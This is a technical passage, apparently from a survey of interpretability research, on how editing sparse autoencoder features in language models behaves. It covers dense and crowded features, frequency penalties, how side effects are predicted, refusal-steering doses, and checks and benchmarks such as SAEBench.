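The unsteered continuation may already favour one side, so the researchers counted only flips, the cases where steering changed the verdict. If steering pushed the text at random, about half the flips would go the right way, but for one pair at layer 13, 81.5% did. This pair distinguished children's mental health from mentions of a podcast in one document, and a restaurant chain's promotions from its financial results in another.

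The researchers then replaced the phrases from the same text with phrases that had activated the features in other texts. For the eleven best pairs, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2.4–5.1% to 53.1–79.8%. If a feature stood for one recognisable concept, phrases from other texts should have helped the judge almost as much as phrases from the same text.

The labels changed in a similar way. A language model described a feature as referring to a particular rock band when given five examples from one text, and to a series of novels when given five from another. When the examples came from five different texts, it produced descriptions such as lists of related items, which would be of little use for predicting the effect of an edit.

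The evidence for binding is suggestive but incomplete. A continuation shares its subject with the text before it, so phrases from that text are easier to match to it whatever the feature does. Comparing these features with ordinary ones that have fixed meanings would have helped, because ordinary features should produce few unclear verdicts in either condition. The success rate also leaves out cases where steering didn't change the verdict, so it doesn't measure how often an edit works. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features might represent something general that people find hard to describe.

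The effect is still predictable within a single text. A researcher who checks which phrases activated the feature can forecast where the edit will push the continuation, but the same forecast would be wrong for the next text. Duan's stability score would probably be low for a context-binding feature, because the edit promotes different words each time. The pointer-like features that Hoang and colleagues describe are similar in this respect.

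### Changing the model's confidence

Other dense features affect how certain the model is. At the last layer, about 40% of dense features were nullspace features. Their activating texts don't suggest a useful label, and neither do the tokens they seem to promote, which are mostly obscure ones that the model rarely saw in training.

Sun and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. They removed the information along each feature's direction and compared the effect on entropy with the effect of doing the same for 50 random features. This edit was stronger than ordinary ablation because it also applied where the feature was inactive. For some nullspace features, the entropy changed far more than for random ones, while for others it barely changed. Removing the direction of the most influential pair made the model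 more confident.

A direction that barely affects the output scores can do this because of normalisation, which rescales the activation vector before the output matrix multiplies it. Write the vector as u + zv, where v is a direction of length one that the output matrix W almost ignores and u is the rest, at right angles to v. Apart from constant factors, the logits are then

logits ≈ W u / √(‖u‖² + z²)

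A large z makes the whole vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the useful part, u, and the logits move closer together. Removing v moves them further apart. If z equals ‖u‖, removing v multiplies every logit by √2. With two possible tokens, a split of 73% to 27% would become about 80% to 20%, but the ranking of the tokens would stay the same.

To test this explanation, the researchers froze the scaling factor at its original value and repeated the edit. The change in entropy became much smaller, as the formula predicts. This is stronger evidence than the steering results because it tests a specific mechanism. The effect also has a fixed description, "makes the model less certain", but finding it required measuring the output distribution.

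Editing a dense feature can therefore have a repeatable effect that researchers can't predict from any fixed topic label. Reading more of the texts that activate the feature probably won't help. To predict the effect, they would need to know which phrases the feature tracks in the current text, or which property of the output it controls.

### A large effect can still be an accident of training

A big change after an ablation doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked features by how much the model's prediction loss rose after ablating each one, then looked for matches in SAEs trained from different random starting points. In five of the ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

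The cause was the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. In these models it accounts for more than 90% of the variance because a few activations are extremely large. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this component with one feature or with several that each point partly along it, and each training run produces a different set.

Suppose one feature's direction is 0.6 times the principal component plus 0.8 times another direction w, and a second feature's is 0.6 times the component minus 0.8 times w. When both activations are 10, the features together add 12 units of the component, and their contributions along w cancel. Ablating the second feature leaves 6 units of the component and 8 units of w that are no longer cancelled. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature's contribution that lay outside the principal component. This reproduced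 88% to 100% of the damage from ablation, which fits the idea that ablation does damage mainly by breaking the cancellation.

Such features were also poor choices for edits. The researchers chose five of the top 50 features and changed their activations to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded features that pointed even slightly along the principal component, the success rates rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively.

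This problem only partly overlaps with the problem of dense features. The study doesn't show that these features fire often, and in Llama-3.1-8B they fired almost exclusively on the first token. Gemma 2 models were much less affected. Gemma-2-2B had two features closely aligned with the principal component, and both recurred in every training run. They may correspond to the pair of opposite features that Sun and colleagues found along the same direction.

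### Rare and dead features

For rare features, the main difficulty is a lack of examples. A feature that fires once in a million tokens gives about ten examples in a sample of ten million. Even if all ten fit the label, the feature's true precision could be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 examples that all fit, the lower limit would be 97%. The same shortage limits tests of an edit's stability, since a researcher can ablate a feature only where it fires.

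Interpretability scores often leave out the rarest features. Smith and colleagues mention that their earlier work sampled only features above a minimum frequency, because there was too little data on the rest. A dictionary's high average score may therefore not reflect its rare features at all.

A few examples from one kind of text can also mislead. Anthropic describes a feature that seemed, from examples in a public dataset, to be about making bombs. When the researchers wrote more varied prompts, the feature fired just as strongly on a username containing "bombay" and on a bomb emoji. Writing new prompts is useful for rare features because it doesn't depend on finding natural examples.

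Whether a feature is rare also depends on the text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that SAEs trained on broad data use most of their limited dictionary for common, generic patterns. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models on 195,000 medical questions and answers, and found better reconstruction and more interpretable, medicine-specific features than with broad data. Such a dictionary may provide the features needed for edits in a narrow field and enough examples to check them.

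Dead features are more common when the limit on active features is lower. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire for five consecutive batches of training data. In their TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small, 26% of features were dead at an L0 of 64, 43% at 32 and 81% at 10.

Ablating a dead feature does nothing, but adding its direction still changes the model's activations. Unless training includes some method for reviving dead features, a TopK SAE stops updating a feature's direction soon after the feature stops firing. Steering with that direction is then much like steering with an arbitrary one, and there are no activating texts to base a label on.

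### Penalising frequent features

Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense features by changing the sparsity penalty of JumpReLU SAEs. If pᵢ is the firing frequency of feature i, their penalty has the form

λ Σᵢ (pᵢ + pᵢ² / p₀)

The first term is the usual L0 penalty. The second is tiny for features that fire much less often than p₀ and grows quickly as firing frequency rises above p₀. With p₀ at 10%, a feature that fires on half of all tokens has a penalty of 3.0λ, while the penalties for 500 features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens add up to about 0.5λ. Under the L0 penalty alone, the total would be 0.5λ in both cases.

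In Gemma 2 9B SAEs with about 131,000 features, the new penalty largely removed the dense tail and left the rest of the distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse at a given L0 than with the standard JumpReLU penalty, but still compared well with that of TopK and Gated SAEs.

To judge interpretability, they weighted each feature's score sᵢ by how often it fires:

weighted score = Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

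Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features and an L0 of 82, and 80 of its features each fire on 20% of tokens. These dense features make up 0.5% of the dictionary but about 20% of all activations, so an unweighted average would barely reflect them. The new penalty tended to do better than the standard one on the weighted score, but the unweighted averages showed no clear pattern.

However, an SAE could lower the penalty by splitting a dense feature into several that are just as hard to interpret. For example, splitting a feature that fires on half of all tokens into ten that each fire on 5% reduces the penalty from 3.0λ to 0.75λ with no change in L0. In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a commenter objected that this could break up directions that really are dense in the model, which was accepted as plausible in the reply. Smith and colleagues also hadn't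 tested the new SAEs on steering.

Splitting would make edits harder, because ablating one of the ten fragments would remove the signal on only a tenth of the tokens where it occurs. Feature absorption already has a similar effect, even without a frequency penalty. According to *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a post that accompanied a set of Matryoshka SAEs, standard SAEs tend to break up general concepts such as parts of speech.

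Having more dense features doesn't necessarily make an SAE worse for steering either. Olmo and colleagues designed an SAE that selects active features partly by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. It had more features that fired on over 10% of tokens than an ordinary TopK SAE with the same L0, but steering with its features raised the probability of their associated tokens more than five times as much on average. That average covers a random sample of features, so the dense ones may have contributed little to it.

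Despite these doubts, Gemma Scope 2, a major public collection, now uses a frequency penalty in all its dictionaries (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). McDougall and colleagues used a strong version, which eliminated every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens. If Gemma 3 has position and confidence signals like those in Gemma 2, these SAEs must either spread them over less frequent features or leave them in the reconstruction error. An edit to any one feature would then reach only part of the signal.

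## How does crowding among feature directions change an edit?

A feature is crowded when its decoder direction lies close to those of other features. By the first-order estimate, editing a crowded feature also moves its neighbours, so the edit should have wider side effects than an edit to an isolated feature. Duan found this pattern in GPT-2 small, but crowding predicted side effects less well in other models. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that crowded features usually needed smaller doses to make a model refuse requests, an apparent advantage of crowding.

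### Measuring crowding

Two measures are common for a single feature i. One is its highest cosine similarity with any other feature, and the other is the mean over its K nearest neighbours:

highest cosine = max over j ≠ i of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

neighbour mean = average over the K nearest j of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

The highest cosine with any neighbour and the mean cosine over 50 neighbours can rank features differently. A feature with one near-copy at 0.9 and 49 other neighbours at 0.1 has a highest cosine of 0.9 but a mean of only 0.12. A feature in a large family of related features, with all 50 neighbours at 0.3, scores 0.3 on both.

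Duan ignores the sign of the cosine, as in these formulas, so a feature with an exact opposite counts as crowded. Khan and colleagues keep the sign and average over 50 neighbours. Whether the sign is kept matters most for dense features, because they often come in opposite pairs and steering with one feature in a pair suppresses the other.

Both measures describe a single feature, whereas c_dec averages over all pairs of features in a dictionary. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, a feature's 50 nearest neighbours make up only 0.3% of its pairs, so c_dec can be low even if many features are crowded. *Tree SAE* averages each feature's highest cosine with another feature, and treats a high value as a sign that several features represent the same information.

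All these measures use decoder directions, the vectors that steering adds. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that encoder vectors are unsuitable for finding redundant features because they act as gates that must point away from typical activations to keep features off most of the time.

Some overlap is unavoidable, so researchers need to know how much would occur by chance. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, use a threshold that random directions are very unlikely to exceed. For M features in n dimensions it is

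√(12 ln M / n)

This gives a threshold of 0.24 for their Gemma-2-2B SAE. The threshold is cautious. It would be 0.17 for 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions, but the closest pair among He and colleagues' random directions had a cosine of only 0.09.

Two features can have a cosine above the threshold and still have unrelated labels. In one of Liu, Wang and Zou's examples, a feature labelled as expressing strong frustration or anger had a neighbour for profanity and strong negative emotions, with a cosine of 0.20. Another feature, for differing perspectives and values in relationships, had a neighbour for technical errors in programming, with a cosine of 0.44. Either the labels are poor or the directions share something the labels don't cover.

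### Why splitting produces close neighbours

When a concept splits over several features, their directions usually share a component, as in Zhang and colleagues' model of a family such as fruit. Suppose the shared component has length 1, each feature's own component has length a, and all these components are at right angles. The cosine between any two of the features is then 1 / (1 + a²), which is 0.5 when the shared and individual components are equally strong (a = 1). In that case, adding a vector of length 10 along one feature's direction adds about 7 along the shared component and 7 along the feature's own component, and moves the activation by 5 along the direction of each other feature in the family.

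Wider dictionaries can hold more such families. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes by swapping groups of features with similar decoder directions between them. The larger SAEs had finer versions of features in the smaller ones, as well as new features. Some finer features seemed to derive from several features in the smaller SAE, so they may overlap with more than one family.

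Khan and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They examined features related to refusal at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. A feature's highest cosine with any neighbour averaged 0.39 in a dictionary of 16,000 features and 0.55 in one of 65,000, and the mean cosine over 50 neighbours rose from 0.19 to 0.32.

Absorption can also cause crowding. If a specific feature absorbs a general concept, its direction becomes a mixture of the two. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) analyses a case where the concepts' directions are at right angles and the general concept is always c times as strong as the specific one. The mixed direction then has a cosine of 1 / √(1 + c²) with the specific concept, so its cosine with the general concept is c / √(1 + c²), which is 0.71 when both are equally strong. When c is small, this overlap is also small. The feature for "short" that absorbed "starts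 with S" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the letter's direction, so a check for crowding could easily miss it.

It is unclear how much of this overlap exists in the model itself. The model may store related concepts in similar directions, in which case an edit that spreads to neighbouring features follows associations the model already has. Alternatively, training the SAE for sparsity may combine a few simpler concepts into composite features, which a different dictionary might avoid.

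### Overlap that ordinary text never uses

A high cosine between two features may have no consequences on ordinary text if they never fire together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore combine the cosine with how the features are used. Their "effective interference" between features i and j is

Iᵢⱼ = cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) · πᵢⱼ · Mᵢⱼ

where πᵢⱼ is the share of tokens on which both features fire, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their activations on those tokens. Suppose M is 100 for two pairs of features. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 that fires together on 0.01% of tokens has an interference of 0.006. A pair with a cosine of only 0.1 that fires together on 10% of tokens has an interference of 1, over 160 times as much.

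Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M. During training, overlap across the whole dictionary rose, while effective interference fell from an early peak. Training evidently reduces overlap mainly between features that fire together and allows it between other features.

Steering can make the overlap between two feature directions matter even when the features never fire together. For example, two split features for different kinds of legal contract might never fire on the same token, so their interference on ordinary text is zero. But adding one feature's direction still moves the activation towards the other's. This effect shows up in the cosine between the directions but not in a measure based on ordinary text.

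The cosine between two decoder directions can also exaggerate an edit's effect on a neighbouring feature's measured activation, because the SAE computes that activation with the neighbour's encoder vector. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, Costa and Tolooshams found that features that often fired strongly together tended to have overlapping decoder directions, but each feature's encoder hardly responded to the other's decoder direction. Editing one of these features might therefore barely change the other's measured activation. But the model's later layers don't use the SAE's encoder, so they may still respond to the overlap.

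### Predicting side effects before an edit

Duan tested whether crowding and other measurements that take little compute can predict side effects. The study used 300 features from each of four pretrained SAEs, leaving out features that almost never or almost always fired. Each edit added the feature's decoder direction with α = 1 at the last token of a 48-token Wikipedia passage. The passages for each feature included some that activated it strongly, some chosen at random and some on which it fired weakly or not at all.

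The main stability score, S_abs, ignores the sign of each cosine. Collateral change per unit of effect is C / E. C is the average number of features that change by more than 0.05 in a fixed panel of later features that fire often, and E is the average size of the logit change. Duan also reports C alone, which can be high simply because an edit is strong.

The predictors fall into four groups:

- **Geometry:** crowding, the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, and the cosine between them.
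- **Activation:** how often and how strongly the feature fires, and how its activations vary.
- **Co-activation:** how many other features fire alongside it, and how evenly.
- **Direct effect on logits:** the size and spread of the scores obtained by multiplying the decoder direction by the model's output matrix.

Duan fitted a linear model to four fifths of the features, predicted the side effects of the rest, and repeated this until every feature had a prediction. Duan scored the predictions with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The table compares firing frequency alone with all predictors except those based on activation strength. The gains are averages over eight measures of an edit's effects.

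| Model | SAE type | Mean crowding | Gain over firing frequency | Strongest single predictor of a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | ReLU | 0.39 | 0.390 | Crowding, for the collateral count (0.466) |
| Pythia-70M | ReLU | 0.37 | 0.421 | Size of the direct logit effect, for the collateral count (0.391) |
| Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU | 0.18 | 0.193 | Encoder length, for stability (0.350) |
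| Llama-3.1-8B | TopK | 0.26 | 0.451 | Size of the direct logit effect, for the collateral count (0.464) |

The full set also outperformed predictors based on activation strength alone, by 0.18 to 0.39. A feature's firing frequency therefore predicts its side effects poorly compared with the other information available before an edit.

Crowding was only part of that information. In Pythia, more crowded features tended to be less stable (correlation −0.360), but a predictive model based on crowding alone could not predict the collateral count. In Gemma, the same kind of model predicted the signed version of stability moderately well (0.306) and the collateral count only weakly (0.172). Hoang and colleagues point out that decoder geometry determines the immediate change in an activation but not how later layers carry that change to the output.

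The correlation of 0.466 in GPT-2 is with the plain count, so it could partly reflect stronger edits. In Llama, edits certainly differ in strength, because the SAE's decoder vectors vary in length and α = 1 therefore produces a larger change for some features than for others. Decoder length correlated at 0.727 with the size of an edit's effect and at 0.414 with the collateral count. Some of the apparent success of geometry in this model may come from predicting the strength of the edit.

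Duan controlled for effect size and activation strength by removing the part of each stability score that they could explain. The remaining differences were still predictable in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. In Gemma, the correlation was 0.24 for signed stability and almost zero for the version that ignores sign.

### Choosing features in advance

A useful prediction should help researchers choose better features. To test this, Duan trained a model on some of the features to predict a combined score:

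Q = Z(S_abs) − Z(log(1 + C / E))

Z puts the two terms on a common scale, so a high Q means high stability and low collateral change. The model then ranked held-out features. Among those with a middling predicted effect size, Duan selected the best and worst, with 25 to 32 features in each group, and steered with both groups on new passages.

| Model | Stability, best / worst | Collateral per unit of effect, best / worst | Differences that survived strict correction |
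|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 | Stability |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 | Collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281 | Collateral |

The correction accounts for the number of comparisons, since one of many may look significant by chance. In GPT-2, the difference in collateral change remained significant only under a milder correction, and only when Duan counted just the main comparisons. This result is the most relevant to crowding because the GPT-2 ranking was based on geometry alone.

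The practical gain is smaller than the difference in the table between the best and worst features, because few researchers would deliberately choose the worst. In GPT-2, choosing the best group instead of random features raised stability by 0.03, less than half that difference.

The evidence is also weaker for Pythia and Gemma, because the best and worst groups differed in the size of their effects. In Pythia, the best features changed the logits by about 14% more than the worst. In Gemma, effect sizes differed only slightly, but collateral change also differed by only about 4%. The collateral result is clearest in Llama, where collateral change was about a quarter lower with almost no difference in effect size.

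Even the best features in Gemma and Llama were unstable. For Gemma, signed stability was 0.096 in the best group and 0.077 in the worst. Unrelated changes in 256 contexts would score about 0.06 rather than 0, because Duan compares each change with an average that includes it. Ranking can identify the better features in a dictionary, but even those are too unstable to rely on.

In GPT-2, Duan also repeated the test at half and twice the dose. The stability of the best features stayed at 0.60, which suggests that these edits were small enough for the first-order estimate to hold. The difference in collateral change was clear at the two lower doses but not at the highest. One possible reason is that a larger dose pushes even weakly affected features past the fixed threshold of 0.05, so the count distinguishes less well between edits.

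### From 32,000 to 128,000 features

The models in this study have different kinds of SAE, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the SAE. Duan therefore repeated the Llama experiment with SAEs four times as wide, keeping the model, layers, text and dose the same.

Prediction still worked. Its gain over firing frequency fell only slightly, from 0.451 to 0.420, but its gain over activation strength fell from 0.386 to 0.266. Choosing features in advance became less reliable. With the full set of predictors, collateral change per unit of effect was 0.248 for the best features and 0.293 for the worst, a difference that was no longer significant (p = 0.088). Stability was 0.260 for the best and 0.222 for the worst, and that difference was not significant either.

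Ranking features by geometry alone did no better than chance in the wide dictionary. The top-ranked features were slightly less stable and had slightly more collateral change than the bottom-ranked ones. Ranking by direct effect on logits identified more stable features, with scores of 0.258 and 0.210, but not features with less collateral change.

This is weak evidence that width caused the change. The best group had less collateral change at both widths, and with groups this small, a difference could easily be significant in one test and not in the next. Duan also replaced the later SAE that measures collateral change with a wider one, so the two counts cover different features. The comparison does show that researchers can't assume a ranking method will carry over to another dictionary for the same model.

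### How much steering does a refusal need?

Khan and colleagues studied the dose an edit needs. Let B(α) be the share of prompts that the model refuses when steered with dose α. The cost of steering with a feature is the smallest dose that raises this share by ten percentage points:

α* = smallest α with B(α) − B(0) ≥ 0.10

They chose features that fired more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and had at least a small effect on the output. They then steered with each feature on 100 safety-related prompts, at eight doses from 0.25 to 20.

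The table shows how α* correlates with neighbour density, which is a feature's mean cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours. A negative correlation means that crowded features tended to need less steering. Layer depth is the layer's position divided by the model's total number of layers.

| Model and layer | Layer depth | SAE width | All features | Only features that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
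| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 16,000 | −0.206 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 65,000 | −0.394 | −0.435 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | 16,000 | −0.222 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 92% | 16,000 | −0.149 | −0.125 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 16,000 | −0.523 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | 16,000 | −0.258 | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 131,000 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
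| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | 131,000 | −0.220 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 50% | 32,000 | 0.275 | about 0.01 |

The paper's headline correlation of −0.546 leaves out features that never reached the target. Leaving them out makes little difference for Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, where only 2 of 75 failed. But at layer 22 of the smaller Gemma, 27 of 100 failed, and including them weakens the correlation from −0.512 to −0.222. The correlations for all features are a better guide because a researcher choosing a feature doesn't know in advance whether it will reach the target.

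Crowding also predicts only the order of the features, not the dose each one needs. Most of the successful features in the first row needed a dose of 2, 3 or 5, and a regression on the geometric measures explained almost none of the variation in the actual doses. A researcher could use crowding to decide which features to try first, but would still have to test several doses.

Even so, in the wider Gemma-2-2B dictionary, neighbour density correlated more strongly with α* (−0.435) than a low-compute alternative, the change in refusals at a dose of 1 (−0.339). Measuring neighbour density also requires no steering.

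### Weaker results at depth and in other models

The link was weakest at the deepest layer tested in each Gemma model. At layer 24 of the 2B model, much of the output became incoherent. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the larger activations there, which made the same nominal doses about 2.5 times as strong as at layer 22. At layer 36 of the 9B model, 46% of features never reached the target. The range of doses may have been unsuitable for these layers, so the results don't show that crowding stops mattering near the output. The link also didn't weaken steadily with depth, since the correlation among successful features in the 2B model became stronger from layer 20 to layer 22.

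In Llama the correlations were small but statistically significant, based on one run with 300 features at each layer. Qwen is an exception. Khan and colleagues describe geometry there as predicting whether a feature responds at all, but the features that failed tended to be more crowded, the reverse of the relation in Gemma. Among the features that succeeded, crowding made no difference. They suspect that Qwen differs because its SAE was trained with BatchTopK and unusually large activations were removed from the training data. The Llama SAE also used BatchTopK, so BatchTopK can't be the whole explanation.

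The study's method of detecting refusals adds further uncertainty. A program searched for phrases such as "I cannot", so it missed answers that declined in other words, for example by objecting to a stereotype. In a check of 160 answers, it found only 46 of the 80 refusals (57.5% recall), though almost all the answers it flagged were refusals.

Khan and colleagues argue that these misses make their correlations too weak. Random misses probably would, but the errors depended on the dose. The program agreed with an independent judge on 78% of all answers, but only 60% at a dose of 10 and 50% at 20. It was therefore most likely to miss successes for features that need strong steering. If crowded features also produced more standard refusal phrases, the misses could exaggerate the correlation.

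### Are crowded features better or worse for editing?

Khan and colleagues attribute their result to neighbouring features, which an edit moves along with its target. If these neighbours also promote refusal, the edit needs a smaller dose. Suppose refusal depends on the total movement along eleven feature directions, and one of them, belonging to a crowded feature, has a cosine of 0.4 with each of the other ten. A dose of 3 along this direction moves the activation by 3 along it and by 1.2 along each of the others, a total of 15. If the feature were isolated, at right angles to the other ten, it would need a dose of 15 to produce the same total.

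Now suppose the ten neighbours are about medicine and have no effect on refusal. The crowded feature then also needs a dose of 15, and that dose moves the activation by 6 along each medical direction. The same crowding that reduced the dose in the first case causes side effects in this one.

Differences in method explain most of the apparent conflict between the studies. Duan counts every later feature that changes, whether or not the change helps, while Khan and colleagues measure only the intended behaviour and chose features related to it. An edit that also moves related neighbours could therefore raise Duan's count and lower the dose Khan and colleagues measure.

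Their data offer some support for this explanation. In Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, the neighbours of easily steered features were on average 3.4 times as closely aligned with a refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. But the researchers defined that direction as the average of the features they had selected, so a feature in a dense group of selected features would tend to have aligned neighbours anyway. A stronger test would include crowded features whose neighbours are unrelated to refusal and check whether they also need less steering.

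The vector α dᵢ has the same effect on the model whatever other directions the dictionary contains, so training a wider SAE with more neighbours would not change that effect. Crowding more likely reflects where a direction points. An SAE may learn many features in a region because the model represents many related concepts there, and the model's later layers may respond to what those concepts have in common.

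Experiments also suggest that deliberately adding neighbours to an edit can help. Liu, Wang and Zou start with a ranked list of features whose activations differ between examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. They take some of the highest-ranked features and add their nearest neighbours from further down the list, giving more distant neighbours less weight. Compared with using only the highest-ranked features, this raised the success rate at making text less toxic on Llama-2-7B from 80.8% to 85.3% with one ranking method. Most other gains were smaller, often one or two percentage points.

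In a separate comparison on Gemma-2-2B, adding neighbours gave a success rate of 70.2%, while adding random candidates gave 67.0%, so the benefit doesn't come just from using more features. Fluency hardly changed, but the study didn't check for other side effects, and it edited many features at once.

Easily steered features may also have wider side effects, but this is an inference because Khan and colleagues did not measure off-target change. It may not hold at the doses people would use. Duan gave nearly all features the same dose, but a crowded feature that needs a fifth of the dose might disturb less overall than an isolated one. Khan and colleagues plan to measure changes on unrelated benchmarks at each feature's α* and at a fixed dose of 1, which would show whether easily steered features have wider side effects in either case.

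Avoiding crowded features could also mean avoiding those that recur across training runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three random starting points and looked for features that recurred in every run. They call this recurrence stability, but it describes the dictionary and not the effects of an edit. With 64 active features per token, a recurring feature was more crowded than a non-recurring one in about 82% of pairs. They had expected isolated features to recur more often, because each training run would be forced to find them.

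Crowded features seem to recur in other dictionaries as the same features, rather than matching only because a nearby direction is easy to find. Lim and colleagues compared the activations of matched features and found a median correlation of 0.90, rising to 0.95 among the most crowded tenth. The second-best matches had almost no correlation. A researcher who selects isolated features to limit side effects may therefore end up with more features that exist only in one training run.

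## How is a feature checked before an edit is relied on?

Before relying on an edit, researchers have to test it on the model and the kind of text they want to use it for. Good benchmark scores for the dictionary and a clear label for the feature are not enough. SAEs with random parts can score almost as well as trained ones on several standard tests, and editing an accurately labelled feature can still change the output in ways the label doesn't suggest.

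### Five checks, from cheap to costly

The first three checks below can be done without an edit. They can give a reason to reject a feature, but only the last two can support relying on one.

| Check | What to look at | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dictionary | L0, histogram of firing frequencies, share of dead features | A badly trained SAE, or a feature that is dead or dense |
| 2. Label | Examples at all activation strengths, label score on new texts | A label that is wrong or too broad |
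| 3. Neighbours | Features with the most similar and the most opposite directions | A concept split over several features, or an opposite feature that works against a clamp |
| 4. Effect | Output at several doses, in contexts unrelated to the label | A feature that detects its concept without promoting it, or promotes it only in some contexts |
| 5. Side effects | Other features, unrelated tasks, fluency | An edit that reaches its target by damaging the rest of the output |

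The researcher first runs the SAE over a sample of the text on which the edit will be used, because firing frequencies depend on the text. An L0 of 1,455, as in Basu and colleagues' SAE, or 80% dead features would be a good reason to look for another SAE. If SAEs with several L0 values exist for the same layer, the researcher can use c_dec to exclude those whose L0 is clearly too low.

Neuronpedia is the usual starting point for the second check. For each feature in many public dictionaries, the site shows a label, the passages on which the feature fires most strongly and the tokens that its direction promotes. Hoang and colleagues, for example, link to its page for a Gemma 2 9B feature that fires on every token after a punctuation mark. The researcher also needs passages on which the feature fires weakly, and texts that contain the concept but were chosen without regard to whether the feature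 fires on them.

The third check is a list of the features closest to the one being edited, with their labels and signed cosine similarities. A near-copy in the list suggests that ablating only one feature will leave much of the concept in place.

The fourth check should mostly use contexts unrelated to the feature's label. If a text is already about refunds, the model will probably keep writing about refunds with or without the edit. A sensible starting dose is well below the feature's natural maximum, and the dose is then doubled until the output breaks down. If the intended effect appears only just before that point, there is little room for error in the dose. Ablation has no dose to vary, but it has to be tested in contexts where the feature fires.

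It helps to set a limit on side effects before looking at the results. For example, the unlearning test in *SAEBench* applies several edits meant to remove knowledge of dangerous biology, and counts only those that leave the model's accuracy above 99% on unrelated questions it could answer before.

### Controls

An edit may seem to work when any edit of that size would have had the same effect. To check this, a researcher can repeat the test with random features that fire about as often and as strongly as the chosen one. Frequency and strength matter most for ablation, because they determine how much it removes. For plain addition, the random features need to be added in the same amount as the chosen one. Duan matched random controls on predicted effect size instead of frequency, which prevents a weak edit from being mistaken for a precise one.

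Suppose that k of n control features do at least as well as the chosen feature. If the chosen feature were no better than a random one, the probability of a result this good would be about

(k + 1) / (n + 1)

With 20 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. That is adequate for one feature chosen in advance, but not for the best of many. Among 50 useless features, two or three would beat all 20 of their controls by luck.

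A test also needs an edit that is known to work, such as a prompt that asks for the target behaviour. If even the prompt seems to have no effect, the researcher's method of detecting the behaviour may be faulty.

An edit that only adds a vector to the activation should be compared with the unedited model. If the edit replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, the baseline should be the unedited reconstruction, as in Hoang and colleagues' method, unless the researcher adds the reconstruction error back. *SAEBench* adds the error back in two of its tests but not in RAVEL, where the error often lowered the score by about 0.02.

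The final test should also use new data. A dose that scored best on one set of prompts will usually score a little lower on another, because its first score was partly luck. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used four separate sets of images in a study of vision models: 4,000 to train the SAEs, 500 to predict which edits would agree, 500 to measure whether they did, and another 500 to repeat the measurement.

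### What SAEBench measures

*SAEBench* is a suite of eight tests for whole dictionaries, released with more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds. Its results are on Neuronpedia, where users can compare SAEs on any two measures. Four of the tests edit features. The last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run can reliably detect. Chanin estimated these values by running tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE.

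| Test | What it measures | Intervention | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction | Replaces the activation but edits no feature | – |
| Automated interpretability | How well a label predicts where a feature fires | None | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing | How well one to five features identify a concept | None | 0.035 with one feature |
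| Absorption | How much other features stand in for a first-letter feature | None | – |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact about an entity and leaves others alone | Swaps feature activations between two entities and reads the model's answers | 0.004 |
| Unlearning | Whether an edit removes knowledge of dangerous biology only | Clamps 10 or 20 features to negative values and reads the model's answers | – |
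| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablation removes, for example, gender from a classifier of professions | Ablates 5 to 500 features and reads a probe | 0.031 with ten features |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating the features for one class harms only that class's classifier | Ablates 5 to 500 features and reads probes | 0.083 with 50 features |

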